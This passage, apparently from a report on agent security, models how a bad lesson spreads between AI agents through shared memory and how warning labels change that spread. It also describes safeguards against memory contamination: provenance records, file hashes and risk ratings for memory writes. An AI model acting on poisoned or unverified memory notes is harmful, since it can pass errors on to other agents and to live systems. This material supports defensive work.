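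The warning might help a network more than a single agent. If it reduced adoption of a bad lesson in the same proportion, it would multiply R, the average number of agents that pick up the lesson from each affected one, by 0.375. An R of 2 would fall to 0.75 and the lesson would die out, but an R of 3 would fall only to about 1.1 and the lesson would keep spreading. This assumes that every copy keeps its label when agents rewrite it. A system could enforce that with a rule like Louck's, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that treating all derived content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

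Besides the warning, Argha's system records who wrote each item and when, and stores hashes of the files the item describes so that an agent can see whether they have changed since. It also rates the risk of each write to memory. The Agentic AI Foundation concludes from this that a memory good enough to help write an explanation isn't automatically good enough to authorise a change to a live system. An agent could use a stranger's note about the payment service in a first draft of the code, then send the service a test request before the program handles anyone's money.
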